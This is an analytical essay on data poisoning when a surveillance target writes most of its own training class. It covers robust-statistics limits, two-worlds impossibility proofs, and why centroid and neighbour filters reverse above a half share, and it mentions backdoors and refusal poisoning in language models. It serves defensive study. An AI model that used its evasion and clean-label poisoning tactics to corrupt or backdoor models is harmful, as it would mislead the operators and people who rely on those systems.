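# Why poisoning defenses break down when an adversary writes most of a data class

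## How a surveillance target comes to write its own training class

Data poisoning means deliberately manipulating the examples a machine-learning model learns from, so that the model later makes mistakes that suit the manipulator. Most research on it concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories (spam or not spam, one face or another). To build a classifier, engineers collect examples, label each one with the right answer, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Anyone who can alter the examples or the labels can therefore alter the model without changing its code.

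Researchers have answered with a large stock of defenses. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, categorised more than 70 of them for computer vision alone. Most defenses assume that honest examples outnumber planted ones, which is fair enough when a vandal slips a few doctored pictures into a public collection of millions. It is a poor assumption when an intelligence agency trains a model to recognise a person, a group or a state from that party's own calls and messages. The party under surveillance, the target, produced the examples itself. If it suspects that someone is listening, it can stage as many of them as it likes. (Papers on poisoning often use "target" for the wrong answer that an attacker wants from the model; "the attacker's chosen label" is a less confusing name for that.)

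### From intercept to model

An agency that wants such a model starts by intercepting calls, messages, and phone network records of which handset connected where and when. Software transcribes and translates speech and reduces each item to features, which are measurements such as the hour of sending or the number of phone masts a handset passed in a week. Analysts then label each item according to what it is or whose it is. All training examples with the same label form a class. The agency trains the model on most of the labelled material, tests it on the rest, and runs it on new traffic. Because people change their phones and habits, the agency periodically retrains the model by repeating this process with newer intercepts.

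One public example is *SKYNET* (2015), a set of June 2012 slides published by The Intercept, in which the US National Security Agency described its search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The analysts started with seven known couriers, each represented by a phone number and a SIM identity, and computed 80 features of how people used and carried their phones. They trained a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, to separate six of the couriers from 100,000 randomly chosen phones, then tested whether it could find the seventh. They repeated this with each courier held out in turn. At a threshold where the model missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The agency then ran its classifiers on about 55 million phones.

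Analysts at the agency labelled the phones in this exercise. They had identified seven as couriers' phones and assumed the random ones were harmless. But the data under those labels came from the people who carried the phones. A companion deck among The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents lists some of the behaviours used as signals: low use with incoming calls only, frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets, frequent powering down, and travel on particular days of the week. A courier can start or stop any of these, some more easily than others.

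The agency decides what to intercept, how to label each item, which algorithm to run and when to retrain, while the target decides what the items contain. But targets can sometimes influence the labels too. When the SKYNET analysts wanted more examples, they searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers that showed "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008% at the same miss rate, but the courier label now depended partly on travel, which people control.

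Control over labels also lets an agency make its own mistakes. Fortune (2024), relaying the accounts of Israeli intelligence sources, describes a system named Lavender that learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The training data included some civil defence workers. No adversary had to arrange that. (The Israeli military disputes the description: The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes its statement that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources.)

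Agencies train models on language as well as on phone records. In March 2025 +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, a cyber unit of Israeli military intelligence, was training a large language model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. The unit already used smaller models to transcribe, translate and classify conversations. One source described a model that picks out people who use words that indicate "troublemaking", and the speakers choose which words they use.

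### Two ways of counting the adversary's share

Suppose an agency has intercepted 1,000 messages from each of 100 senders and trains a model to name the sender of a message, with one class for each sender. One sender is hostile and knows about the interception. The other 99 write as they always do.

How much of the training data did the adversary write? Of the whole set, 1,000 messages in 100,000, or 1%. This is the global share. Of the class that bears its own name, it wrote 1,000 in 1,000, or 100%. This is the class share, *s*. In general, if the adversary wrote *m* examples in a class of *n*, and the whole set holds *N*, then the global share is *m/N*, the class share is *m/n*, and the class share equals the global share multiplied by *N/n*. With 100 equal classes the multiplier is 100:

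| Messages the adversary wrote in a class of 1,000 | Global share | Class share (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 100% |

The upper rows can describe cases such as an outsider who forges a few messages in an honest sender's name, or a label that covers several people. SKYNET's courier class held seven people. One courier who behaved deceptively would have supplied 14% of the class, and four would have supplied 57%. If all seven had followed the same instructions from their organisation, they would have supplied 100% of the class, and their global share, among roughly 100,000 phones, would have been 0.007%.

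Both figures measure how much the adversary wrote, which is an upper limit on how much it poisoned. An example is poisoned if somebody made or altered it to mislead the model, even if the label is correct, and honest if it reflects how its source behaves when not trying to mislead the model. The hostile sender may leave most of its 1,000 messages honest, since it has business to conduct. But it alone decides how many to poison, and the analysts can't easily find out what it chose.

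Overall accuracy, the usual measure of success, hides all this. A model that correctly names the sender of every message from the 99 honest senders, but gets every message from the hostile one wrong, is right on 99,000 of 100,000 messages, or 99%. Averaging accuracy across senders does not help, because 99 scores of 100% and one of zero also average 99%. In the SKYNET data, missing all seven couriers would have lowered overall accuracy by 0.007 percentage points.

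An analyst who looks at the hostile sender's class alone will see the zero only if the test messages resemble what the sender will write later. They may not, because the held-back messages come from the same 1,000 as the rest. If the sender staged them all in the same way, the model will recognise the held-back ones too and may score 100%, and it will start to fail only when the sender stops staging messages. The SKYNET test had the same weakness, because the courier that analysts held out each time may have been under the same orders as the other six. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes evaluation as a test on clean validation data and warns that well-made attacks pass it. The agency has no validation data for the hostile sender's class that it knows to be clean, unless it obtains some by a route the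 sender does not control.

### What the target may want

The hostile sender's simplest aim is to avoid being identified. While the agency collects training data, the sender adopts habits it can drop later, such as opening with a stock greeting, misspelling certain words and sending only at night. The model learns to identify the sender by these habits. When the sender has something to hide, it writes plainly and by day, and the model attributes the message to one of the other 99 senders. Cinà and colleagues call this aim error-generic, because any wrong attribution will do.

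A target may instead have an error-specific aim, which is to be mistaken for a particular person. Suppose it wants its later messages attributed to sender 42, a trader whose messages analysts stopped reading long ago. The target keeps its messages very different from the trader's while the agency collects training data, then adopts the trader's habits afterwards. Because the training data contains those habits only under the trader's label, the model assigns the target's later messages to the trader. If the target instead imitates the trader during collection, the model will classify some of the trader's later messages as hostile. Resemblance alone can put a person near the top of such a list. According to the slides, the phone that SKYNET scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to a man who worked for Al Jazeera, a news network whose staff have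 other reasons to travel.

Planting a trigger is harder. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen label whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. In the standard attack, the attacker adds examples that contain the trigger and already carry the chosen label. A surveillance target does not write the labels. If it puts an odd phrase into all its messages, the model will associate the phrase with the target's own class, which its secret messages need to avoid. The target might still cause many false alarms by getting other people to repeat the phrase. But to get its secret messages past the model, it needs some of its material to carry a harmless label. It could run a second account that analysts take for an ordinary sender. Or, if the agency sorts messages into "routine" and "operational" rather than by name, it could write many dull messages that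 contain the phrase. Analysts would correctly label them routine, and the model might learn to treat the phrase as a sign of routine traffic.

In most of these schemes every label is correct, which makes them a form of what researchers call clean-label poisoning. Cinà and colleagues describe it as the option for an attacker who faces experts or automated procedures that check the labels. That attacker makes changes too slight for anyone to see, but a surveillance target can change its messages as much as its work allows, because nobody holds an unaltered original to compare them with.

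### The usual attacker is an outsider

Published threat models mostly describe a different attacker, an outsider who gets a little material into a large and otherwise clean dataset. Cinà and colleagues grade attacks by the percentage of the training set that the attacker controls, where up to 10% is small, up to 30% is medium, and anything above that is high. The hostile sender, at 1%, is a small attacker on this scale. Hershkovitz calls the same kind of measure the "poison rate" and reports that efficient attacks often need less than 5–10% of the dataset, sometimes far less. In one experiment, 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter language model.

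An outside attacker has to get material into the training data and keep it from standing out among honest examples of the same kind. A surveillance target has neither problem, because the agency works hard to collect the target's material, and there may be no honest examples of that kind to compare it with.

This makes ordinary precautions less useful. Hershkovitz recommends provenance records and cryptographic signatures, which show where an item came from and whether anyone has altered it since. For a message intercepted from the hostile sender, they would confirm that the hostile sender wrote it. Hershkovitz concedes that the cryptographic tools depend on trustworthy sources, but does not discuss the case where the source is the adversary.

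Other recent defense writers do not separate the two cases either. Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* covers an April 2024 talk by Jennifer Swanson, a US Army official responsible for data and software. "I don't think our data is poisoned now," she said, but she worried about what would happen in a war with a near-equal power. For language models, her remedy was to train on a trusted, verified military dataset inside a secure environment. She was more concerned about the algorithms that will inform battlefield decisions, and admitted that the Army did not yet fully know how to run a secure development pipeline for them. A firewall keeps outsiders from tampering with a file of intercepts, but it doesn't stop a surveillance target from shaping the file through the messages he writes.

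In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti argues that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' military AI, by cyber intrusion or through human agents with access to a laboratory, a contractor or a store of training data. He rates a compromised engineer on the other side as both the surest method and the riskiest. He mentions camouflage and decoys only as something to pair with corrupted reconnaissance data. But if a rival's sensors record the decoys and the rival later trains on the recordings, the decoys have poisoned the model without an agent or an intrusion.

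Hershkovitz comes closest to describing this, though more in the examples than in the analysis. The memorandum's list of six main routes for poisoning omits a target's own intercepted traffic. It covers public datasets and web scraping, the supply of ready-made models, insiders and hired labellers, training shared among many parties, documents that a system looks up while running, and data brokers. But in one example, a foreign actor manipulates forum posts for months so that a model built on them underestimates hostility in certain regions. In another, a secure site trains its face recognition on subtly altered photographs of an insider, who can then enter undetected. If every photograph of that insider was altered, 100% of that class was poisoned. Hershkovitz presents this as an example of clean-label poisoning and does not mention the poisoned share.

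No one has publicly documented a surveillance target corrupting an agency's model through its own intercepted traffic. Hershkovitz's four leading cases are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, attacks on Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, the Russian-linked Pravda network of fake news sites, and a study of drug dosing. None involves a surveillance target's intercepted traffic, and researchers staged two of them as demonstrations. A closer parallel is an episode Cinà and colleagues mention in passing, in which extremists tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. Presumably few people had ever posted a correctly labeled picture under that phrase, so a small group could supply most of the images Google had for it while contributing a negligible share of its images overall.

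The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has happened, because an agency that discovered one would have good reason to keep quiet. If the agency missed the poisoning, it would notice only that its model seldom found the target.

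## The clean-majority assumption and why half is the limit

An agency whose model seldom finds the target could try a more careful training algorithm to cope with staged messages. Statisticians have studied a version of this problem since the 1960s, under the name of robust statistics, and found that no algorithm can cope once the adversary controls half of the data.

### The median and its breakdown point

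Suppose an analyst wants a typical figure for how many phone masts a handset passes in a week, and has seven weeks of records: 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 12. The mean and the median (the middle value when sorted) are both 10. Then the owner sends the phone on a long bus tour, and the 12 becomes 1,000. The mean rises to about 151, but the median stays at 10. If the owner fakes three of the seven weeks, the median still lies between 8 and 12, whichever weeks he picks, but if he changes four of them to 1,000, the median becomes 1,000.

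*The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) defines an estimator's breakdown point as the smallest fraction of observations that, if replaced, can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing a single value can do this to the mean. The median's breakdown point is 4/7 for seven values and approaches one half as the sample grows.

No estimator tolerates a larger share of corrupted values than the median, provided that adding the same amount to every observation adds that amount to the estimate. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, contains a short proof. Suppose an estimator stays within a known distance of the right answer even after half the values have changed. Take the honest records, make a copy with a huge number added to each value, and build a third set from half of the originals and half of the copies. The third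 set differs from the originals in half its values and from the copies in half its values, so its estimate must lie near both, which is impossible if the added number is large enough.

Half is an upper limit, and some estimators break down below it. Davies and Gather give an example with two features and three records at the corners of an equilateral triangle, where altering one record can move the estimate arbitrarily far for any estimator that rotates and rescales with the data. An estimator that ignores the data, such as one that always returns 10, can exceed the limit but is useless. The definition of breakdown also fits classifiers poorly, because a classifier picks from a fixed list of labels and its output can't move arbitrarily far. For classifiers, one has to count mistakes instead.

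### Mixing honest and arbitrary data

The standard model of contaminated data goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964. Each observation comes from the honest distribution *P* with probability 1 − *s*, and from an arbitrary distribution *N*, which the adversary chooses, with probability *s*. The analyst sees only the mixture:

(1 − *s*)*P* + *sN*

Here *s* is the adversary's share of the class, assuming pessimistically that it poisons everything it writes. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, also define a stronger model, in which the adversary inspects the finished sample and replaces up to a given fraction of it, which must be below one half. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025) likewise assumes that most points are honest under both models. The clean-majority assumption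 is therefore part of the problem's definition, whatever algorithm is used.

An adversary who writes less than half of a class can still hide a good deal. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) shows that an adversary with share *s* of the class can make two honest behaviours look the same if the distance between them is at most *s*/(1 − *s*). The adversary supplies whatever the other behaviour has and the real one lacks. If the distance is *d*, this missing part amounts to (1 − *s*)*d* of the class, so the adversary can supply all of it when (1 − *s*)*d* is at most *s*.

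Suppose an analyst finds that exactly half the messages in a class went out at night. The habits of the honest authors could then lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Class share (*s*) | Distance the adversary can hide | Honest messages sent at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 49.5% to 50.5% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 44% to 56% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 33% to 67% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 17% to 83% |
| 50% | 1 | 0% to 100% |

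A larger sample doesn't narrow the ranges, because they already assume the analyst knows the mixture exactly. Diakonikolas and Kane make the same point about averages. Even when the honest data follow a bell curve, the unavoidable error in estimating its centre is proportional to the contaminated share, however many observations there are. According to *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (2025), no single estimate can have a worst-case guarantee once that share passes one half.

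### Two worlds with the same data

The hostile sender in the running example wrote all 1,000 messages in its class, which makes the impossibility easy to prove. We write *Q* for its staged night-time style and *P* for a plain daytime style. In one possible world, the sender always writes like *Q*. In the other, it writes like *P* when it has business to conduct and like *Q* only while the agency is collecting training data. The other 99 senders behave identically in both worlds, so the agency collects the same 100,000 messages and a deterministic algorithm will produce the same model.

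Later the agency intercepts a plain daytime message from an unknown phone. In the first world, the sender always writes like *Q*, so somebody else wrote this message. In the second world, the sender was staging and may well have written it; suppose it did. The model receives the same text in both worlds and returns the same answer, so it is wrong in one of them.

Randomness in the training algorithm, as in a random forest, doesn't help. Let *p* be the probability that the trained model attributes the message to the hostile sender. The data are the same in both worlds, so *p* is too. In the world where the sender always writes like *Q*, this attribution is wrong, so the model errs with probability at least *p* (it may also attribute the message to the wrong bystander). In the world where the sender was staging, only this attribution is right, so the model errs with probability 1 − *p*. The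 two error probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one is 50% or more. This holds for any algorithm, amount of computing power or number of messages.

The model could still be excellent if the sender's staged style happens to match its real one. But the agency can't tell from the data whether the styles match. To find out, it needs some fact that would differ between the two cases, such as a message the sender never expected anyone to collect, or a reason the sender couldn't have kept up the act.

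An adversary who writes half of a class can make it impossible to tell which half is honest. Suppose a label covers two people, one honest and one deceptive, whose messages the agency can't tell apart, and each supplies 500. The class holds 500 messages in style *P* and 500 in style *Q* whether the honest person writes like *P* and the deceptive one like *Q*, or the reverse. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, use this symmetry to explain why a single answer is unattainable at one half, and suggest returning two answers instead. An adversary with more than half can create the same symmetry by writing the surplus messages honestly. When the adversary has less than half, the analyst can side with the larger group, but only by assuming that the larger group is the honest one.

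### Adversaries who look before they act

The sender in this proof fixes its plan before seeing the sample. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) examines what an adversary gains by looking at the sample first. An oblivious adversary can change only the distribution that examples come from, while an adaptive one intercepts the actual examples before deciding what to add or remove.

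Lechner and colleagues studied a family of distributions that a learner can identify from clean data. Earlier work by Ben-David and colleagues implies that a learner can also cope when an oblivious adversary adds examples. Lechner and colleagues proved that no learner can cope with an adaptive adversary, even if the permitted error is a large fixed multiple of the adversary's share of the data.

Each distribution in the family occasionally produces a telltale example that reveals which distribution it is, so a learner only has to wait for one. An adaptive adversary deletes these examples as they appear, and because they are rare, a small budget is enough. An adversary who can only add examples gets the same effect by inserting telltale examples from rival distributions, so the learner can't tell which ones are genuine.

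The proof is a two-worlds argument that allows the altered samples' distributions to differ slightly between the worlds. If the total variation distance between them is at most *ζ*, every learner fails in at least one world with probability at least (1 − *ζ*)/2. The distance in this construction is at most 1/8, so the failure probability is at least 7/16, or about 44%.

A sender who rereads every draft and holds back any that contains a revealing slip is behaving like the adversary who deletes. Still, the practical importance of the result is doubtful. Lechner and colleagues call the problem "somewhat contrived". *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) had already shown that, for a broad range of tasks, a learner can cancel the advantage by collecting a larger sample, whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of possible examples, and training on a random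 part of it. This method doesn't cover the new result, because the distributions there have no limit on the number of possible examples. Phone records with 80 features, each measured to finite precision, do have a limit, so the agency probably needs only extra data to deal with an adversary who looks first. When the adversary wrote the whole class, looking first gives it no advantage, since it already knows what it sent.

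### What a bound on the global share can promise

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved a similar limit for a classifier's error rate. They assumed an adversary who has full knowledge of the algorithm and replaces each training example with probability *η*. For nearly any classification task, no algorithm can then guarantee an error rate below *ε* unless *η* is below *ε*/(1 + *ε*).

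*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a proof that needs only two kinds of input, a common kind that makes up 1 − *ε* of the traffic and a rare kind that makes up *ε*. Two candidate rules agree about the common kind and disagree about the rare one. The adversary replaces a fraction *η* of the data with rare examples that have the wrong label, which leaves correctly labelled rare examples as (1 − *η*)*ε* of the data. The two quantities are equal when *η* = *ε*/(1 + *ε*). The learner then sees the rare kind equally often under each label and has no basis for choosing between the rules. If it picks the wrong one, its error rate is *ε*.

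Turned around, the formula gives the smallest error that anyone could promise, which is *η*/(1 − *η*). In the running example the global share is 1%, so the figure is 0.01/0.99, or about 1.01%. A model that gets only the hostile sender's messages wrong, but all of them, has an error rate of 1% and keeps the promise with a little to spare. No cleverer algorithm could offer a tighter promise on the strength of the global share alone. The guarantee is true, and an analyst who wants to know about the hostile sender learns nothing from it. (Researchers have since proved a related impossibility for subpopulations, groups within the data that have no label of their own.)

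The guarantee improves if the model may toss a coin when it classifies. According to *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999), the limit on *η* then becomes 2*ε*/(1 + 2*ε*), which *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives as the limit for all algorithms. A coin toss is wrong only half the time, so the adversary has to contest a kind of input twice as common to do the same damage. If the adversary's global share is 1%, the best possible error guarantee falls to about 0.505%, which still allows the model to misclassify half the hostile sender's messages, in agreement with the 50% in the two-worlds proof.

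Kearns and Li's original theorem is closer to what the agency needs because it measures corruption within each class. Diochnos assumes a single stream of examples, whereas Kearns and Li gave the learner one stream for each class and required an error rate below *ε* in each. If the adversary corrupts 10% of each class, no learner can guarantee an error below 11% in both. When the corrupted share is one third, that limit rises to 50%, and at one half it reaches 100%. These numbers do not carry over exactly to the hostile sender, who corrupts only one class. Kearns and Li define their model only for shares below one half, so it does not cover a class whose only author is hostile.

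The tolerable share shrinks further if the agency trains only on examples from one class. Kearns and Li considered rules such as "feature 3 and feature 17 but not feature 40", built from *n* yes-or-no features. An algorithm that must learn such a rule from positive examples only, and succeed nearly every time, can tolerate a corrupted share of less than *ε*/(*n* − 1), where *ε* is the permitted error. With 80 features, the number SKYNET used, and a permitted error of 10%, that is about 0.13%, or roughly one message in a class of 1,000.

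Random label errors are much easier to tolerate than deliberate ones. Suppose random errors flip each label in a two-class problem with probability *η*. Diochnos shows that a model with a true error rate of *R* then disagrees with the resulting labels at a rate of *η* + *R*(1 − 2*η*). If 40% of the labels are flipped, a perfect model disagrees with 40% of them and a model with 10% error disagrees with 42%. Given enough examples, the better model still has the lower disagreement rate. At 50%, the multiplier 1 − 2*η* is zero and every model disagrees with half the labels, so half is the limit even for random flips.

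An adversary does damage long before reaching half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the corruption rate in several adversarial models as essentially a lower bound on any algorithm's error. Diochnos distinguishes noise, where chance decides which examples can be tampered with, from poisoning, where the adversary picks them. At a 1% corruption rate, chance would select about ten messages from each of the 100 senders, whereas the hostile sender concentrates all the corruption in one class.

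### Telling a planted pattern from a natural one

An analyst can't count on the staged messages looking odd. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can detect planted patterns in general without assuming something about the data or the attack, even when the attack is small. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone, so each altered picture was still a plausible example of a cat. A model trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else.

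The other example leaves the training data untouched. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and pasting a small tennis ball into an unrelated picture can make a model label the picture "tennis ball". By most definitions that is a backdoor, though nobody planted it. There is no principled reason for a detector to flag the hats but not the tennis balls. The hostile sender's stock greeting raises the same difficulty, because many honest people also open every message with a stock greeting.

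Every defense therefore needs an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues found four kinds in the literature. They did not examine what happens to each assumption when one party wrote nearly all of a class, but the answers follow fairly directly from what the assumptions require.

Many defenses assume that poisoned and honest examples form separate groups in the model's internal representation, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. An attacker who knows this can make the groups overlap. When *s* is close to 1, the attacker doesn't need to, because the class contains hardly any honest examples, and a filter that discards the smaller group will discard them.

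Other defenses measure how suspect examples affect accuracy. Khaddaj and colleagues cite one that assumes poisoned examples never improve a model's performance on clean ones, and they point out that clean-label attacks can break this assumption. When *s* is near 1, the analyst has almost no clean messages from the class to measure performance on. Held-back messages from the same class can't be used instead, because the sender staged those too.

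A certificate is a proof that a prediction would stay the same despite changes to a stated number of training examples. It is useful only if the features the model needs appear in more examples of the clean data than the adversary can alter. Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that real datasets meet this condition, because many important features are rare. In the running example, the adversary can alter 1,000 messages, and no sender's personal habits appear in more than 1,000 messages under that sender's name. The condition therefore fails for every sender's class, hostile or honest.

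The remaining kind of assumption is about the trigger itself, for instance that it is small. This can hold even when the adversary writes nearly all of a class, because a three-word phrase is three words long whether it appears in 1% of the class or in all of it. But the hat defeats some defenses that rely on this kind of assumption, and a surveillance target can change its whole manner of writing. The assumption helps only if something outside the agency's data keeps the target's changes small.

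Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is strong if adding one training example that contains it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. To illustrate the measure, they put a red square on 1% of a set of small images, relabeled those images, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the set. Their defense finds and removes the examples that carry the strongest feature. If the stock greeting were the strongest feature in the agency's intercepts, the defense would remove all 1,000 of the hostile sender's messages and leave the agency with no class to train on. That might be the right outcome, but the defense would do the same to an honest sender with an equally distinctive greeting.

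## Outlier filters

The agency could instead discard individual messages that look unusual compared with the rest of their class. Engineers call this outlier removal or data sanitization, and the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still lists it as a first line of defense against poisoning. The reasoning is that a poisoned example must differ from honest ones to change what the model learns, so a filter should detect the difference.

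Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe filters in which the defender computes a summary of the training data, scores every example by how badly it fits the summary, discards the worst scorers (5% of each class in their experiments) and trains the model on the rest. The defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned, so they have to compute the summary from honest and poisoned examples together.

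### Three ways to score an example

The simplest summary is the centroid of each class, which is the average of its examples' features. Write *x* for the features of an example, *μ* for the centroid of its class and, in a problem with two classes, *ν* for the centroid of the other. The sphere rule keeps the example if it lies within a distance *r* of its own centroid:

‖*x* − *μ*‖ ≤ *r*

The slab rule ignores every direction except the one that separates the two classes. It keeps the example if it has not strayed too far from its centroid along the line between them:

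|(*x* − *μ*) · (*μ* − *ν*)| ≤ *t*

Suppose the centroids lie at (0, 0) and (10, 0), with *r* = 7 and *t* = 50. An example of the first class at (0, 8) is 8 away from its centroid, so the sphere rule discards it, but the slab rule keeps it because its slab score is 0. Another example of that class, at (6, 0), passes the sphere rule, but the slab rule discards it because it lies more than halfway to the other centroid, which gives it a slab score of 60. The sphere rule depends on an estimate of one centroid, and the slab rule depends on estimates of both. Peri, Gupta and colleagues warn in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) that an adversary can easily shift a centroid when the class has few examples.

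The loss filter uses a trained model as its summary of the data. Loss measures how badly a model's answer fits an example's label. The defender trains a model on everything, discards the examples with the highest loss and trains again. (TRIM and SEVER, two more elaborate defenses, repeat a similar cycle.) In *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) use a version that sorts examples by the probability the model gives to their labels, cuts the list where that probability rises most steeply, and repeats until the result settles. They explain that this works because the training set still contains "a significant majority of unpoisoned data", and they tested it with up to 10% poison.

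In the running example, the honest majority is in the other 99 classes, where it doesn't help. Suppose the hostile sender stages 950 of its messages and writes the other 50 plainly. The staged messages have low loss because they fit what the model has learned about this sender. The 50 plain messages have high loss because they look like someone else's, so the filter removes them first.

Poison can have low loss even when it is rare. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a test on a language model with 10,000 training examples, 1% of them poisoned to make the model refuse certain requests. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random would have. Refusing is easier to learn than writing a proper answer, so high loss did not distinguish the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

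Neighbour filters compare each example with the *k* examples most similar to it. One kind, which Koh and colleagues tested, discards an example if even its nearest neighbours are far away. Another kind compares an example's label with those of its neighbours. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) relabels each example according to its neighbours' labels, while Peri and colleagues discard any example whose label is not the most common one among its neighbours. In one of their experiments, this method removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. A filter based on distance from the centroid found only 395 of the 800.

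Nearest-neighbour filters estimate the makeup of each neighbourhood, and the adversary can corrupt that estimate by supplying the neighbours. Li, Miller and colleagues (2022) point out in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* that relabelling fails once there are enough poisoned examples to be one another's neighbours. Peri and colleagues address this by setting *k* above twice the number of poisoned examples, so that these can never form a majority of any neighbourhood.

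For a sender who staged all 1,000 messages, *k* would have to exceed 2,000. At *k* = 2,001, a staged message has the other 999 as neighbours, plus 1,002 messages from the 99 remaining senders, or about ten each if spread evenly. The hostile sender's label is no longer the majority but is still by far the most common, so the filter keeps the message. Peri and colleagues noted that this could happen in principle, but in their image data a neighbourhood usually contained only two classes.

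### How the centroid filter reverses

The effect of the class share *s* is easiest to calculate for the sphere rule. Let the honest examples in a class have mean *h* and the poisoned ones mean *p*, a distance *d* apart. The class centroid is the weighted average

*μ* = (1 − *s*)*h* + *sp*

Subtracting *h* gives *μ* − *h* = *s*(*p* − *h*), so the honest mean lies *sd* from the centroid. Subtracting *μ* from *p* gives (1 − *s*)(*p* − *h*), so the poisoned mean lies (1 − *s*)*d* from it. With *d* = 10:

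| Class share (*s*) | Honest mean to centroid | Poisoned mean to centroid |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 100% | no honest examples | 0 |

Suppose a filter discards the farthest 5% of a class of 1,000 messages, ignoring variation within the poisoned and honest groups. At *s* = 5%, it discards exactly the 50 poisoned messages. At *s* = 90%, it discards 50 of the 100 honest ones, which raises the poisoned share of the class to 94.7%. A second pass would leave two or three honest messages. The same rule now removes honest messages because they become the outliers once *s* passes one half.

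At *s* = 100%, the centroid is the average staged message, so the filter can only remove atypical staged messages, such as unusually long ones. If the sender slips and writes one plain message among 999 staged ones, that message lies 9.99 from the centroid, and the filter deletes it first even though it is the only honest evidence in the class.

Variation within the groups moves the turning point. If honest examples typically lie a distance *a* from their own mean and poisoned ones a distance *b* from theirs (both as root mean squares), the average squared distances from the class centroid are *a*² + *s*²*d*² and *b*² + (1 − *s*)²*d*². These are equal when

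*s* = 1/2 − (*a*² − *b*²)/(2*d*²)

If *d* = 10, honest messages vary by *a* = 6, and staged messages are all alike (*b* = 0), the reversal happens when staged messages make up 32% of the class. A sender who always stages messages in the same way therefore needs well under half of the class, while one whose staged messages vary more than the honest ones needs over half.

Replacing the average with a median doesn't remove the problem, because the median breaks down once half the examples in the class are poisoned. If the clean and poisoned examples each form a tight cluster, the filter is more reliable below that share but more likely to keep poisoned examples and discard clean ones above it.

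A filter given *h* would have no turning point. Honest messages would be near 0 and poisoned ones near *d*, whatever share of the class was poisoned. If the target had staged the whole class, such a filter with a fixed radius smaller than *d* would discard all of it, and the agency would at least learn that something was wrong.

### The same rules with true and estimated centroids

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much that knowledge helps. They compared a hypothetical "oracle" defender, who knew the true centroid of each class, with one who had to estimate the centroids from poisoned data. Both applied the sphere and slab rules and then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The attacker knew the clean data and the defense, and could add examples but not alter existing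 ones.

"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" calculates a limit on the damage that any attack could do, rather than testing a few attacks. Its algorithm repeatedly finds the example that the current model fits worst, among those the filter allows, and adjusts the model towards it. This produces an upper limit on the loss and an attack that comes close to it. The paper calls the limit a certificate, although it covers the error of the whole model and not a single prediction. The limit is approximate. It assumes that the dataset is large enough for training and test results to agree, and that the filter does not discard clean examples that matter.

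The first dataset, MNIST-1-7, contains 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens. With 30% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% for the oracle, and no attack they tried pushed it above 4%. An attack on the defender with estimated centroids raised the error from 1% to 40%, when guessing would give about 50%. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, they certified an error of at most 10% for the oracle, while an attack on the defender with estimated centroids raised the error from 1% to 22%.

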